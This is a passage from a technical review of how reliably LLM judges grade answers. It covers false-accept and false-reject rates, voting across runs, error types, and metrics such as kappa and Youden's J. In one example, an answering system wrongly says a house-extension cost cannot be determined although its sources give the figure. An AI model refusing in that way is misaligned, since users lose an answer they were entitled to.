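| Gemma 2 27B | 15% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 10% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4% | 0% |

By the usual definition, the 15% would be the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted. But Goldie and colleagues give only the total of 100 verdicts, not how many answers were correct, so the 15% could equally mean 15 false accepts among all 100 verdicts. *Beyond Case Law* calculates its 10.8% false-reject rate in this second way, as a share of all verdicts.

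The scores in the paper help a little. The models it tested on GSM8K scored between 65% and 79%, so a sample of 100 answers would probably include 21 to 35 wrong ones. If all three judges graded the same 100 answers, only one mix in that range fits the published percentages as rates within each class, after rounding: 73 correct answers and 27 wrong ones. With that mix, the two readings give very different results:

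| Published figure | If it is a share of all 100 verdicts | If it is a share of the true class |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B, 15% | 15 false accepts, FAR 55.6% | 4 false accepts, FAR 14.8% |
| GPT-4o, 10% | 10 false rejects, FRR 13.7% | 7 false rejects, FRR 9.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, 4% | 4 false accepts, FAR 14.8% | 1 false accept, FAR 3.7% |

Both readings are arithmetically possible. A share of all verdicts seems more likely, because the paper gives no denominator other than the total of 100 and summarises a similar check on HotpotQA as "4% false positives and 1% false negatives".

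The difference between the two readings is larger than the sampling error. For Gemma, the Wilson interval is 37% to 72% on the first reading and 6% to 32% on the second. On the first reading, Gemma accepted more than half of the wrong answers, which would be a serious problem, while the 15% rate on the second looks tolerable. Goldie and colleagues chose Gemini 1.5 Pro to grade GSM8K, and it made the fewest errors on both readings.

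If false accepts make up a share s of all verdicts, the false-accept rate is s / (1 − θ), where θ is the share of answers that are truly correct. The better the model under test, the more s understates this rate. For example, if 90% of the answers are correct and false accepts make up 4% of all verdicts, the false-accept rate is 40%.

Rates of 0% are affected too. GPT-4o's 0% false-accept rate is based on only 27 wrong answers, so the upper limit on its true rate is about 10.5%. With zero errors in 100 wrong answers, the limit would be 3%. Publishing the four counts would show how many answers each rate is based on, and would take no more space than the two percentages.

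### Verdicts that change between runs

A judge can also give different verdicts on the same answer. At the temperature Liu and colleagues used, o1's 5 false accepts might have been 3 or 8 on another run. The Wilson interval already accounts for this variation, because each verdict in a single run reflects both the choice of question and the randomness of the judge. It doesn't account for changes to the prompt or model version.

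Lowering the temperature makes a judge's verdicts more consistent between runs but does not eliminate the variation. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) cites earlier tests in which judges repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0 and as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found that verdicts still varied at temperature 0 with a fixed model version. In that study's leaderboard ranking of models, most of the uncertainty came from the limited number of prompts, and little came from variation between runs. With a fixed budget, adding questions is therefore likely to reduce uncertainty more than adding runs, at least when the judge is fairly stable.

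The usual remedy for unstable verdicts is to run the judge several times and take the majority verdict. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a single verdict matched the majority of 50 runs 86.6% of the time. Agreement rose to 90% with the majority of about 3 runs and to 95% with 11. These figures measure consistency rather than accuracy, because the majority of 50 runs can itself be wrong.

The effect on the error rates depends on how the errors are spread. If a judge accepts a particular wrong answer with probability q on each run, and the runs are independent, a majority of three accepts it with probability 3q² − 2q³. This is lower than q when q is below one half and higher when q is above it. Three imaginary judges, all with a false-accept rate of 10% on a single run, show the consequences:

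| How the judge errs | FAR, one run | FAR, majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts every wrong answer 10% of the time | 10% | 2.8% |
| Always accepts one wrong answer in ten, never the others | 10% | 10% |
| Accepts one wrong answer in eight 80% of the time, never the others | 10% | 11.2% |

The same calculation applies to false rejects, so voting can lower one rate and raise the other. *Probabilistic Guarantees for Reducing Contextual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) assumes the favourable first case. It assigns the judge one fixed probability of accepting a correct answer and another of accepting a wrong one, and treats repeated calls as independent. Real judges get some answers wrong nearly every time, which limits the gain from voting.

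Experiments suggest that voting usually helps somewhat. *Rating Roulette* (2025) found that a majority of three runs beat the average single run on balanced accuracy, the mean of sensitivity and specificity. Turning off random sampling made verdicts repeatable but less accurate. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, tested six judges that checked long reports and coding sessions against specific requirements, and found that most of the improvement came within three to five votes. Neither study shows how much voting would help on short factual answers, where verdicts may already be more stable.

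The voting rule also affects the error rates. If each run of a judge errs independently 10% of the time on both correct and wrong answers, a majority vote of three runs reduces both rates to 2.8%. Accepting only when all three runs accept lowers the false-accept rate to 0.1% but raises the false-reject rate to 27.1%. The researcher should therefore measure the error rates with the same number of runs and the same voting rule that the judge will use in practice.

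Repeated runs do not enlarge the labelled set. Five runs on 600 wrong answers produce 3,000 verdicts, but an interval calculated with n = 3,000 would be too narrow. Resampling by question avoids this problem if each question keeps the verdicts from all five runs.

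## Which errors judges make on question answering

A false-accept rate averages over every wrong answer in the labelled set, but judges detect some kinds of wrong answer far more reliably than others. For example, as mentioned earlier, GPT-4 Turbo is lenient towards underspecified answers. Thakur and colleagues found this by sorting the wrong answers among 900 Llama 2 7B outputs by type of error. Their example question asks for the five Tudor monarchs other than Lady Jane Grey, and the reference answer is "Henry VII, Henry VIII, Edward VI, Mary I and Elizabeth I". The table gives the share of each type that two of the best judges of 2024 accepted.

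| Type of wrong answer | Example | GPT-4 Turbo accepted | Llama 3 70B accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong entity | James I in place of Henry VIII | 1.7% | 3.4% |
| Underspecified | "Edward, Mary, and Elizabeth", without numbers | 66.1% | 76.7% |
| Too few entities | Only four monarchs | 20.0% | 40.0% |
| Too many entities | All five, plus James I | 9.9% | 9.9% |
| Other | "I'm sorry but I do not know" | 80.0% | 60.0% |

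The last three types have at most 24 answers each, so their rates are rough estimates. The difference between the first two is much too large to be due to chance.

The frequency of underspecified answers is less clear. Their published share is 37.3% of the wrong answers, but the five shares add up to 131%, so either some answers have two codes or one figure is a misprint. If the shares should total 100%, the other four types leave only 6.7% for underspecified answers. A share of 6.7% would give GPT-4 Turbo an overall false-accept rate of about 8% on the wrong answers, close to its rate on the whole labelled set, while 37.3% would give about 28%. Even at 6.7%, underspecified answers would account for more than half of its false accepts.

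### Correct answers that judges reject

Thakur and colleagues also gave the judges answers copied word for word from the list of references. The judges should have accepted all of them, but many judges rejected some. The smaller judges sometimes relied on their own knowledge instead of the references, and a judge was more likely to accept an answer when the matching reference came early in the list. Running exact match first, as Gekhman and colleagues did, prevents these wrongful rejections and takes almost no compute.

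Other false rejects come from correct answers in an unfamiliar form. *SLMJury* tested sixteen open models of up to 14 billion parameters as judges on mathematics and multiple-choice questions, with the reference answer in the prompt. The best judges sometimes rejected correct solutions with uncommon notation or an unusual derivation on competition mathematics problems, although the judges' instructions were to compare only the final answers. They also rejected correct answers to questions that depend on context, such as who a pronoun refers to.

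### A model of leniency

Thakur and colleagues use two probabilities to measure whether a judge leans towards accepting or rejecting answers. The judge gives the right verdict with probability P<sub>c</sub>. Otherwise it guesses, and the guess is "correct" with probability P<sub>+</sub>, whether or not the answer is correct.

Under this model, the judge accepts a wrong answer only if it guesses and the guess is "correct". It rejects a correct answer only if it guesses and the guess is "incorrect". The error rates are therefore:

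FAR = (1 − P<sub>c</sub>) × P<sub>+</sub>

FRR = (1 − P<sub>c</sub>) × (1 − P<sub>+</sub>)

The false acceptance rate (FAR) and the false rejection rate (FRR) add up to 1 − P<sub>c</sub>, so P<sub>c</sub> equals Youden's J. It also follows that P<sub>+</sub> = FAR / (FAR + FRR). When P<sub>+</sub> is above one half, the judge is more likely to accept a given wrong answer than to reject a given correct one.

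The published derivation starts from counts and reaches the same place. It writes the true accepts, as a share of all answers, as

t<sub>P</sub> = θ × [P<sub>c</sub> + (1 − P<sub>c</sub>)P<sub>+</sub>]

where θ is the share of answers that are truly correct. Dividing by θ gives the sensitivity, and subtracting that from 1 gives the false-reject rate above. With t<sub>N</sub> for the true rejects, the derivation ends at

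P<sub>c</sub> = t<sub>P</sub>/θ + t<sub>N</sub>/(1 − θ) − 1

which is again Youden's J.

Because the model uses two numbers to describe two error rates, it fits any imperfect judge that does better than chance, so a good fit is not evidence that judges guess. Thakur and colleagues support the model by showing that P<sub>c</sub> rises and falls with Scott's π, a measure of agreement with human labels, but any sensible measure of accuracy would do the same. The error types are evidence against guessing, because a judge whose guesses ignored the answer would accept every type of wrong answer equally often, whereas GPT-4 Turbo accepted 1.7% of one type and 66.1% of another. P<sub>+</sub> is still a useful summary of whether a judge leans toward accepting or rejecting answers.

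### How a lenient judge can reject more than it accepts

Thakur and colleagues report that most of their judges are lenient, with P<sub>+</sub> well above one half. This seems to conflict with their other finding, that the judges that agree best with people tend to make more false rejects than false accepts.

Both can be true, because P<sub>+</sub> compares rates and the second finding compares counts. As a share of all answers, the false rejects minus the false accepts come to

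θ × FRR − (1 − θ) × FAR = (1 − P<sub>c</sub>)(θ − P<sub>+</sub>)

False rejects therefore outnumber false accepts whenever θ is greater than P<sub>+</sub>. A judge can be twice as likely to accept a wrong answer as to reject a correct one and still make more false rejects, if enough of the answers are correct.

The next table applies the model to the study's 2,511 correct and 1,089 wrong answers, for which θ is about 0.70. The error rates and counts follow from the published values of P<sub>c</sub> and P<sub>+</sub>.

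| Judge | P<sub>c</sub> | P<sub>+</sub> | FAR | FRR | False accepts | False rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.87 | 0.69 | 9.0% | 4.0% | 98 | 101 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.88 | 0.82 | 9.8% | 2.2% | 107 | 54 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.87 | 0.90 | 11.7% | 1.3% | 127 | 33 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.77 | 0.82 | 18.9% | 4.1% | 205 | 104 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.74 | 0.87 | 22.6% | 3.4% | 246 | 85 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.66 | 0.99 | 33.7% | 0.3% | 367 | 9 |

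Among the good judges, only GPT-4 Turbo makes more false rejects than false accepts. The two large Llama 3 models agree with people about as well as GPT-4 Turbo does, but they make two to four times as many false accepts as false rejects.

The scores each judge gave provide a check, since each false accept raises a score and each false reject lowers it. Averaged over the nine models, people marked 69.8% of the answers correct. GPT-4 Turbo marked 68.6% correct, Llama 3.1 70B 71.2% and Llama 3 70B 72.4%. For the five Llama judges in the table, the model predicts the average score to within 0.3 points. For GPT-4 Turbo, its prediction is about one point off, because the actual scores imply 42 more false rejects than false accepts, while the model predicts three more.

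The model does badly for the other five judges, and worst for JudgeLM, a 7-billion-parameter LLM trained specifically for judging. JudgeLM's published P<sub>+</sub> of 0.19 would make it very strict and give an average score of about 54%, but it marked 74.5% of the answers correct. A P<sub>+</sub> of 0.81 would give about 73%, so the published figure may be the probability of guessing "incorrect".

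### Small judges in 2026

In *SLMJury*, false accepts made up about 60% to 65% of the errors of the three best judges. The best judge, Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter Phi-4, was wrong on 10.45% of its verdicts. About 68% of the solutions it graded were correct, weighted by the size of each benchmark. If the 60% to 65% share holds for Phi-4 alone, it accepted about 20% to 21% of the incorrect solutions and rejected about 5% to 6% of the correct ones.

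The true false-accept rate may be lower, because some of the labels look wrong. A program, not a person, labelled the solutions by extracting each final answer and comparing it with the dataset's. On ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice school science questions, eight judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters all scored between 87.3% and 88.0% when they could reason at length. Checking whether two answers name the same option is easy, and it would be odd for models of such different sizes to fail on the same 12% of cases. More likely, the program misread some correct answers and labelled them incorrect.

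HellaSwag, a set of sentence-completion questions, shows a similar ceiling. The strongest judges all scored between 79% and 80% on it, and roughly 60% of Phi-4's errors came from it. The finding that small judges mostly err by accepting wrong answers therefore depends heavily on a single benchmark.

Reasoning before a verdict changed the kind of errors judges made as well as the number. On GSM-Plus, a set of altered school mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-3B fell from 96.0% accuracy to 85.5% when it reasoned first. Its new errors were mostly on solutions with partly correct reasoning and a wrong final answer, where it followed the student's argument and was misled by plausible steps. On WinoGrande, which tests what pronouns refer to, reasoning raised Qwen3-4B from 71.4% to 94.6%. Of the thirteen judges that *SLMJury* tested both ways, eight did better on mathematics without reasoning, and eight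 did better on general questions with it.

### The same kind of answer can cause either error

The studies discussed so far suggest that judges are lenient, but other results suggest that judges are strict when they have a reference answer. This table compares six judges on the same scale.

| Judge | Questions | FAR | FRR | P<sub>+</sub> |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | TriviaQA | 11.7% | 1.3% | 0.90 |
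| Phi-4 | Mathematics and multiple choice | about 21% | about 6% | about 0.8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | TriviaQA | 9.0% | 4.0% | 0.69 |
| o1 | Six datasets, answers written to order | 0.8% | 1.5% | 0.36 |
| The judge in *Beyond Case Law* | Legal questions | 3.2% | 15.0% | 0.18 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | EVOUNA | 2.7% | 19.8% | 0.12 |

Much of the difference probably comes from the labels. The TriviaQA annotators marked underspecified answers as wrong, while the raters in *Beyond Case Law* marked them as correct, so the same kind of answer causes false accepts in the first study and false rejects in the second. DeepSeek's many false rejects are partly due to gaps in EVOUNA's reference answers.

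The prompt also affects how often a judge accepts wrong answers. Llama 3.1 8B accepted about 19% of wrong answers in Thakur and colleagues' test, but 83.7% with the more ambiguous prompt that Liu and colleagues used.

*SLMJury* added instructions to the prompt telling judges to be strict or lenient. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 86.8% to 76.6% when it was told to give partial credit and forgive minor errors, because it began to accept wrong solutions with plausible reasoning. If these solutions account for the whole drop, it newly accepted about a third of all wrong solutions. The small model Phi-4-mini fell from 87.6% to 75.7% when it was told to be strict and allowed to reason at length, because it rejected correct answers. The instructions had little effect on Qwen3-14B, whose accuracy without long reasoning varied by only 0.08 points across six of them.

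### Whose answers the judge grades

Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *Eval-Pair Matrix*, tested larger models from 2026 as judges of one another's answers. For each question, a language model changed one fact wherever it appeared in the source passages, for example changing a rise in attendance at women's basketball games from 48% to 35%. GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash answered from the altered passages, then judged every answer against the original passages without knowing which fact had changed. The judges had no reference answer, so their error rates are not directly comparable with those above.

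This table shows how often each judge accepted an answer that had adopted the altered fact.

| Judge | GPT-5.4's answers | Grok 4.3's answers | Gemini 3.5 Flash's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 21.9% | 18.4% | 16.8% |
| Grok 4.3 | 22.2% | 20.4% | 14.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 13.6% | 15.0% | 9.4% |

All three judges missed the fewest errors in Gemini's answers, so a false-accept rate measured on one model's answers may not hold for another's. This matters when a judge is used to compare models.

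A judge might also be more lenient with answers from its own model. The table can't be used to test this because each column contains different answers, so Selvam and Ghosh compared the three judges on identical answers. The judge that matched the answering model caught the planted error 0.5 percentage points less often than the other two, with an interval from 2.7 points less to 1.7 points more. Any favouritism in catching these errors is small on average.

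The form of the answer made a larger difference. The judges accepted 15.4% of answers that repeated only the altered value and 33.3% of those that gave both the altered and the original value, perhaps because the correct value was present. They flagged none of the answers that gave only the original value (42 verdicts).

The false-reject rate is harder to interpret. Across all verdicts, the judges flagged 19.2% of the answers that had avoided the altered fact. Of these 209 flags, 176 were on answers in which the model refused, called the evidence insufficient or pointed out a conflict in it. Grok refused or called the evidence insufficient in 24.7% of its answers, and GPT-5.4 did so in 5.4%. This helps explain why 78% to 80% of the flags on Grok's answers concerned the planted error, compared with 89% to 94% for GPT-5.4's.

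A human reviewer then checked 25 of the apparent false rejects and confirmed none of them. In 22 cases the judge had found a real but different error, in two the label was wrong, and one was unclear. The labels recorded only whether an answer had adopted the altered fact, while the judges looked for any factual error. The 25 cases were not a random sample, so a corrected rate can't be calculated from them, but 19.2% is clearly far too high. The false-accept rates may also be somewhat too high, since only six of nine apparent false accepts were genuine.

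### What goes into the judge's prompt

A judge without a reference has to rely on the question, the answer and whatever it learned in training. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) measured how much worse judges perform in this situation by giving the same judges an answer with and without the material it was supposed to agree with, such as retrieved passages or a news article.

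In one example, a user asks what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The answering system had passages that gave a price per square foot, but it replied that the cost could not be determined. The judge found no error in three separate runs without the passages, but flagged the answer when it was given them. Refusals like this seem careful and honest, and a judge can only tell that they are wrong by checking the source.

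On LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark for checking claims against their sources, three judges had a balanced accuracy of 0.565 to 0.587 without the source and 0.775 to 0.795 with it. Since J is twice the balanced accuracy minus 1, it rose from about 0.15 to about 0.57. Every judge did better with the source than any judge did without it, although the most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest.

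A reference answer is less widely useful to a judge than a source. Kumar and colleagues found that it helped on questions with a single answer, the kind in most of the datasets discussed here. In news summarisation, it made the judge less precise, where precision is the share of the judge's complaints that point to a real error. Giving the judge the article improved precision, but adding a correct reference summary removed 82% of that gain. With the reference summary alone, the judge did no better than with neither text. Two good summaries can select different facts, so the judge may be treating differences from the reference as mistakes. Questions with several acceptable answers could cause false rejects in the same way, especially if the dataset lists only one of them.

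Irrelevant or misleading material also makes judges less accurate. Placing the true source among ten unrelated documents lowered the share of errors that the judge found by 2 to 5 percentage points. A plausible but wrong document of the same length as the source raised the number of false complaints from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. The judge kept 98% of its ability to find errors when it saw only the most relevant 11% of the text.

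Kumar and colleagues recorded their predictions before running the experiments, and only 32 of the 81 they tested met the numerical threshold. The measured effects are therefore more trustworthy than the theory behind them. When the researchers varied four parts of the prompt separately, the source accounted for the whole gain in finding errors. Stating the answer's requirements reduced false complaints the most, by 3.59 per error-free answer, which is another reason to give the judge the same rules as the annotators.

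## What a single agreement or accuracy score hides

Many studies report one figure for a judge, such as the share of its verdicts that match the human labels. This figure doesn't show whether the judge errs by accepting wrong answers or by rejecting correct ones, and it can change even when the judge stays the same.

Take two imaginary judges. The lenient one accepts every correct answer and 20% of the wrong ones, while the strict one rejects every wrong answer and 20% of the correct ones. On 500 correct and 500 wrong answers, each makes 100 errors, so both have an accuracy of 90%. For any other mix,

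accuracy = θ × (1 − FRR) + (1 − θ) × (1 − FAR)

where θ is again the share of correct answers.

| Correct answers in the set | Lenient judge's accuracy | Strict judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82% | 98% |
| 30% | 86% | 94% |
| 50% | 90% | 90% |
| 70% | 94% | 86% |
| 90% | 98% | 82% |

Each judge's error rates are the same in every row, but someone who picks the judge with the higher score will choose the lenient one after testing on a strong model's answers and the strict one after testing on a weak model's.

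A real LLM judge can make mostly one kind of error. The judge in *Beyond Case Law* agreed with people on 88.3% of the answers, and 92% of its errors were false rejects, meaning correct answers it marked wrong. If 28% of the answers had been correct instead of 72%, the same false-reject and false-accept rates would have produced about 93.5% agreement.

Shu (2026), in *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, compared two ways of checking computer programs. A majority vote of seven LLM judges, which leaned towards false rejects, was right 82.4% of the time. A check that ran only the first fifth of each program's tests was right 87.6% of the time. A correct program passes all its tests, including the first fifth, so this check never rejects one. Its errors, 12.4% of all verdicts, are therefore all false accepts. If a fifth of the programs were faulty, the check would have accepted 62% of the faulty ones.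 *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends measuring the false-accept rate directly because overall accuracy can hide a high one.

### Six summaries of the same four counts

In the next table, N is the number of answers, a is the share the judge accepts, and p<sub>o</sub> is the accuracy. "Correct" is the positive class.

| Measure | Formula | What it ignores | Depends on the class mix? |
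|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, or percent agreement | (TA + TR) / N | Whether errors are false accepts or false rejects | Yes |
| Precision | TA / (TA + FA) | Every rejected answer | Yes |
| F1 | 2TA / (2TA + FA + FR) | True rejects | Yes |
| Cohen's κ | (p<sub>o</sub> − p<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − p<sub>e</sub>), with p<sub>e</sub> = θa + (1 − θ)(1 − a) | Which kind of error costs more | Yes |
| Scott's π | As for κ, but with p<sub>e</sub> = m² + (1 − m)², where m = (θ + a)/2 | Which kind of error costs more | Yes |
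| Balanced accuracy | (sensitivity + specificity) / 2 | How common each class is, and which error is larger | No |

Applied to the two imaginary judges, they give these values:

| Measure | Lenient, 50% correct | Strict, 50% correct | Lenient, 90% correct | Strict, 90% correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| Precision | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| F1 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
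| Cohen's κ | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| Scott's π | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.42 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The lenient judge's precision rises from 0.83 to 0.98 only because it has fewer wrong answers to accept. *From blue November to broader diagnosis* shows the same effect for medical tests in a simulation of 500,000 tables. Precision changed with the share of patients who had the disease, while sensitivity and specificity did not.

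F1, which combines precision and sensitivity, depends on which class the researcher calls positive. When 90% of the answers are correct, the strict judge's F1 is 0.89 if "correct" is the positive class and 0.53 if "wrong" is, although its verdicts are identical. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (Ferrer, 2022) describes a classifier that has an F1 above 0.6 but makes as many errors as calling every item negative would. Of 1,000 items, 100 are positive, so calling every item negative produces 100 errors. The classifier also makes 100 errors, because it misses 10 positives and raises 90 false alarms.

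### Correcting for agreement by chance

Cohen's κ compares a judge's observed agreement with the labels to the agreement expected if it gave random verdicts at its usual acceptance rate. When 90% of answers are correct, the strict judge accepts 72% of all answers. Random verdicts at that rate would match the labels 67.6% of the time, so the judge's 82% accuracy yields a κ of only 0.44.

Cohen's κ corrects for chance agreement, which exposes a judge that accepts nearly everything but also makes κ depend on the proportion of each class in the data. *Why Cohen's Kappa should be avoided as performance measure in classification* (Delgado and Tibau, 2019) reports unbalanced cases in which the worse of two classifiers gets the higher κ.

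Scott's π assumes that the judge and the human annotators accept the same share of answers, and it estimates that share by averaging their two rates. Cohen's κ uses each rater's own acceptance rate, so it penalizes a judge less for accepting more answers than people do. Thakur and colleagues replaced κ with π because this is one of the faults they wanted to measure.

In practice, π and κ rarely differ much. The chance term in π exceeds the one in κ by (θ − a)²/2, which is 0.005 when the judge's score is 10 points off. This is fortunate, because one appendix of the study labels the formula for κ as π, so it is unclear which one produced the published values.

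*Reliability without Validity* found large gaps between raw agreement and κ in 21 judge models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The judges chose the better of two responses rather than comparing an answer with a reference. On MT-Bench, a set of such comparisons labelled by people, every judge's κ was 34 to 41 points below its raw agreement. A judge with 85% agreement had a κ of about 0.48.

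Correction for chance probably explains less than half of the gap between raw agreement and κ. With two equally common labels, chance agreement is 50%, so 85% agreement gives a κ of 0.70. The agreement figure leaves out pairs that people called a tie, while κ seems to include them, so the two figures probably cover different comparisons. Raw agreement and κ can be compared directly only when both are calculated on the same items.

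### High agreement and a score that is far off

Thakur and colleagues found that percent agreement differed little between their judges. Llama 3 8B agreed with people on more than 80% of the answers, but its score on Scott's π, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.59. It marked 83% of the answers correct on average, 13 percentage points more than people did.

They also report that judges with more than 90% agreement could still misstate a model's score by more than 10 points, which is impossible on a single set of answers. The error in the score is the difference between false accepts and false rejects, divided by the number of answers, while the disagreement rate is their sum divided by the same number. The error therefore can't be larger than the disagreement rate, which is below 10% for these judges.

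This is probably because the agreement figure is an average over all nine models, while the error concerns one of them. Llama 3.1 8B is an example. Its error rates, given earlier, imply an average agreement of about 91%, and its scores for eight of the nine models were within 4.25 points of the human scores. But it gave the chat version of Llama 2 13B 70.5% where people gave 56.5%, so its agreement on that model's answers was at most 86%, despite the higher average.

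A high π doesn't guarantee that a judge's scores will be close to human ones either. Thakur and colleagues report that scores stayed within 5 points of the human ones when π was above 0.8. But in their table of scores, two judges with an average π of 0.88 each had larger errors for the same Llama 2 model. Llama 3 70B was off by 7.5 points and Llama 3.1 70B by 8.25.

### The case for Youden's J

Sensitivity and specificity don't depend on the class mix, but they may not settle which judge is better, since one judge can have higher sensitivity and the other higher specificity. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue for combining them in Youden's J. They want a measure that meets three criteria: it stays the same when the class mix changes, it stays the same when the class names are swapped, and it reflects performance on both classes. Accuracy fails the first, while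 precision and F1 fail all three.

Collot and colleagues' main argument for Youden's J is that researchers often use a judge to compare how frequently two models do something. J is the factor by which the judge shrinks the true difference between the two rates, so a higher J leaves a larger difference to detect. They recommend reporting balanced accuracy, which ranks judges in the same order as J, because readers are used to a scale on which guessing scores 50%.

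The first example compares two judges on 1,000 responses, 83 of which break a safety rule. A violation counts as positive here, so sensitivity and specificity are swapped compared with question answering, but Youden's J is the same either way.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Violations caught, of 83 | 63 | 47 |
| Harmless responses flagged, of 917 | 133 | 69 |
| Sensitivity | 0.76 | 0.57 |
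| Specificity | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Accuracy | 84.7% | 89.5% |
| F1 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Cohen's κ | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Youden's J | 0.61 | 0.49 |

Judge B has the higher accuracy, F1 and κ, but Judge A has the higher J. Accuracy is a particularly poor measure here, because a judge that never flagged anything would have an accuracy of 91.7%, higher than either judge's, but a J of 0.

In the second example, 200 of 1,000 responses are violations. Judge A catches 50 of them and wrongly flags 20 harmless responses, while Judge B catches 40 and wrongly flags none. Accuracy is 83% for A and 84% for B, while J is 0.225 for A and 0.20 for B. The difference in J is too small to support a choice between them, because its 95% interval would include zero even if A caught every violation that B caught.

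Collot and colleagues also simulated 100,000 scenarios. Each had three judges with random error rates and five models with violation rates between 1% and 50%. For each measure, they selected the judge that scored highest on a labelled set, then checked whether it also ranked the five models best.

| Measure used to select the judge | Best judge selected | Average loss in correctly ordered pairs of models |
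|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 75.2% | 3.3 points |
| F1, averaged over both classes | 70.7% | 4.9 points |
| Accuracy | 67.5% | 6.7 points |
| F1 | 61.7% | 9.4 points |

Picking a judge at random would succeed about a third of the time. Balanced accuracy had a larger advantage when violations were rare in the labelled set. Increasing the set beyond 1,000 to 2,000 labels helped little.

The simulated judges are not very realistic. Both error rates were equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, so about half of the judges were worse than guessing. Few researchers would shortlist such a judge, and the results don't show how much the choice of measure matters among three decent judges.

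### Limits of J for ranking models

The simulation also assumes that each judge has the same error rates on every model's answers. Collot and colleagues acknowledge that real judges may not, and Llama 3.1 8B's 14-point error on one model shows how far a real judge can depart from this assumption.

In Thakur and colleagues' data, one grader ranks models well despite making many errors. Containment, the looser string-matching rule, marked 55.0% of the answers correct on average, while people marked 69.8% correct. It must have rejected at least 21% of the correct answers, so its J is at most 0.79, compared with 0.87 for Llama 3 70B. Yet its rank correlation with the human ordering was 0.99, compared with 0.93 for Llama 3 70B. Containment underrated every model by 10 to 22 percentage points, so their order barely changed. With only nine models, some nearly tied, the difference between 0.99 and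 0.93 may be due to chance, but containment's lower J did no visible harm to its ranking.

J also doesn't account for sampling noise. If a judge flags a share v of the responses and the responses are independent, the number of responses needed to detect a given difference between two models is roughly proportional to v(1 − v)/J². Judge A flags 19.6% of the responses and Judge B flags 11.6%, so A's measured rates are noisier. For two models with violation rates near 8.3%, this extra noise almost cancels the advantage of A's higher J, and B would need only about 2% more responses than A. At violation rates near 30%, B would need roughly 20% more.

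The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), another common summary, takes this noise into account. For the matrix as a whole it equals

MCC = J × √(P(1 − P) / (v(1 − v)))

where P is the true share of violations. Judge A has an MCC of 0.43 and Judge B 0.42. Ferrer objects to MCC because, between two systems with the same J, it favours the one with more lopsided verdicts, which is not a merit in itself. The objection is sound for a general measure of quality. For ranking models it is weaker, because lopsided verdicts do make the measured rates less noisy.

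### When the two errors cost different amounts

J gives the two error rates equal weight, which is often mistaken for treating the two kinds of error as equally bad. An error in the rarer class changes that class's error rate more, so it lowers J more. Among Collot and colleagues' 1,000 responses, one missed violation lowers J as much as 11 false alarms.

*A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* (Smits, 2010) worked out this implied weighting for medical tests. It showed that J gives false positives and false negatives equal weight only when half of the people tested are ill, although Youden's original article described the two errors as equally undesirable. If a quarter are ill, missing one ill person counts as much as misclassifying three healthy ones. In an example with three possible thresholds, J selects the middle one whether 25% or 75% of the patients are ill. If both errors are equally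 bad, the highest threshold is best at 25% and the middle one at 75%.

The alternative is to state the costs. Ferrer recommends *expected cost*, which for a judge is

expected cost per answer = c<sub>FA</sub> × (1 − θ) × FAR + c<sub>FR</sub> × θ × FRR

Here c<sub>FA</sub> is the cost of one false accept and c<sub>FR</sub> the cost of one false reject. If both costs are 1, the expected cost is 1 minus accuracy. If each cost is inversely proportional to the size of its class, minimising the expected cost is the same as maximising balanced accuracy. A researcher can also replace the labelled set's θ with the share expected in use.

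For the safety judges, a missed violation is a false accept and a false alarm is a false reject. The table sets the penalty for a false alarm at 1 and adds up the penalties for each judge's errors on the 1,000 responses. The last column shows the total for a judge that gives every response the same verdict, using whichever verdict has the lower total penalty.

| Cost of a missed violation | Judge A | Judge B | Same verdict every time |
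|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 153 | 105 | 83 |
| 2 | 173 | 141 | 166 |
| 4 | 213 | 213 | 332 |
| 10 | 333 | 429 | 830 |

Judge A catches 16 more violations but raises 64 more false alarms, so it is the better choice only if a missed violation costs more than four times as much as a false alarm. If a missed violation costs only twice as much, choosing by J gives the wrong judge, and Judge A has a higher expected cost than passing every response unread. Ferrer divides the expected cost by the figure in the last column, so a judge with a value above 1 isn't worth using at those costs.

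The lenient and strict judges from the start of this section show the same problem in question answering. Both have a J of 0.80, so J can't distinguish them. On 1,000 answers of which 900 are correct, the lenient judge makes 20 false accepts and the strict one makes 180 false rejects. The strict judge is preferable only if a false accept is more than nine times as bad as a false reject. If only 500 of the answers are correct, each judge makes 100 errors, and the strict one is preferable if a false accept is worse than a false reject.

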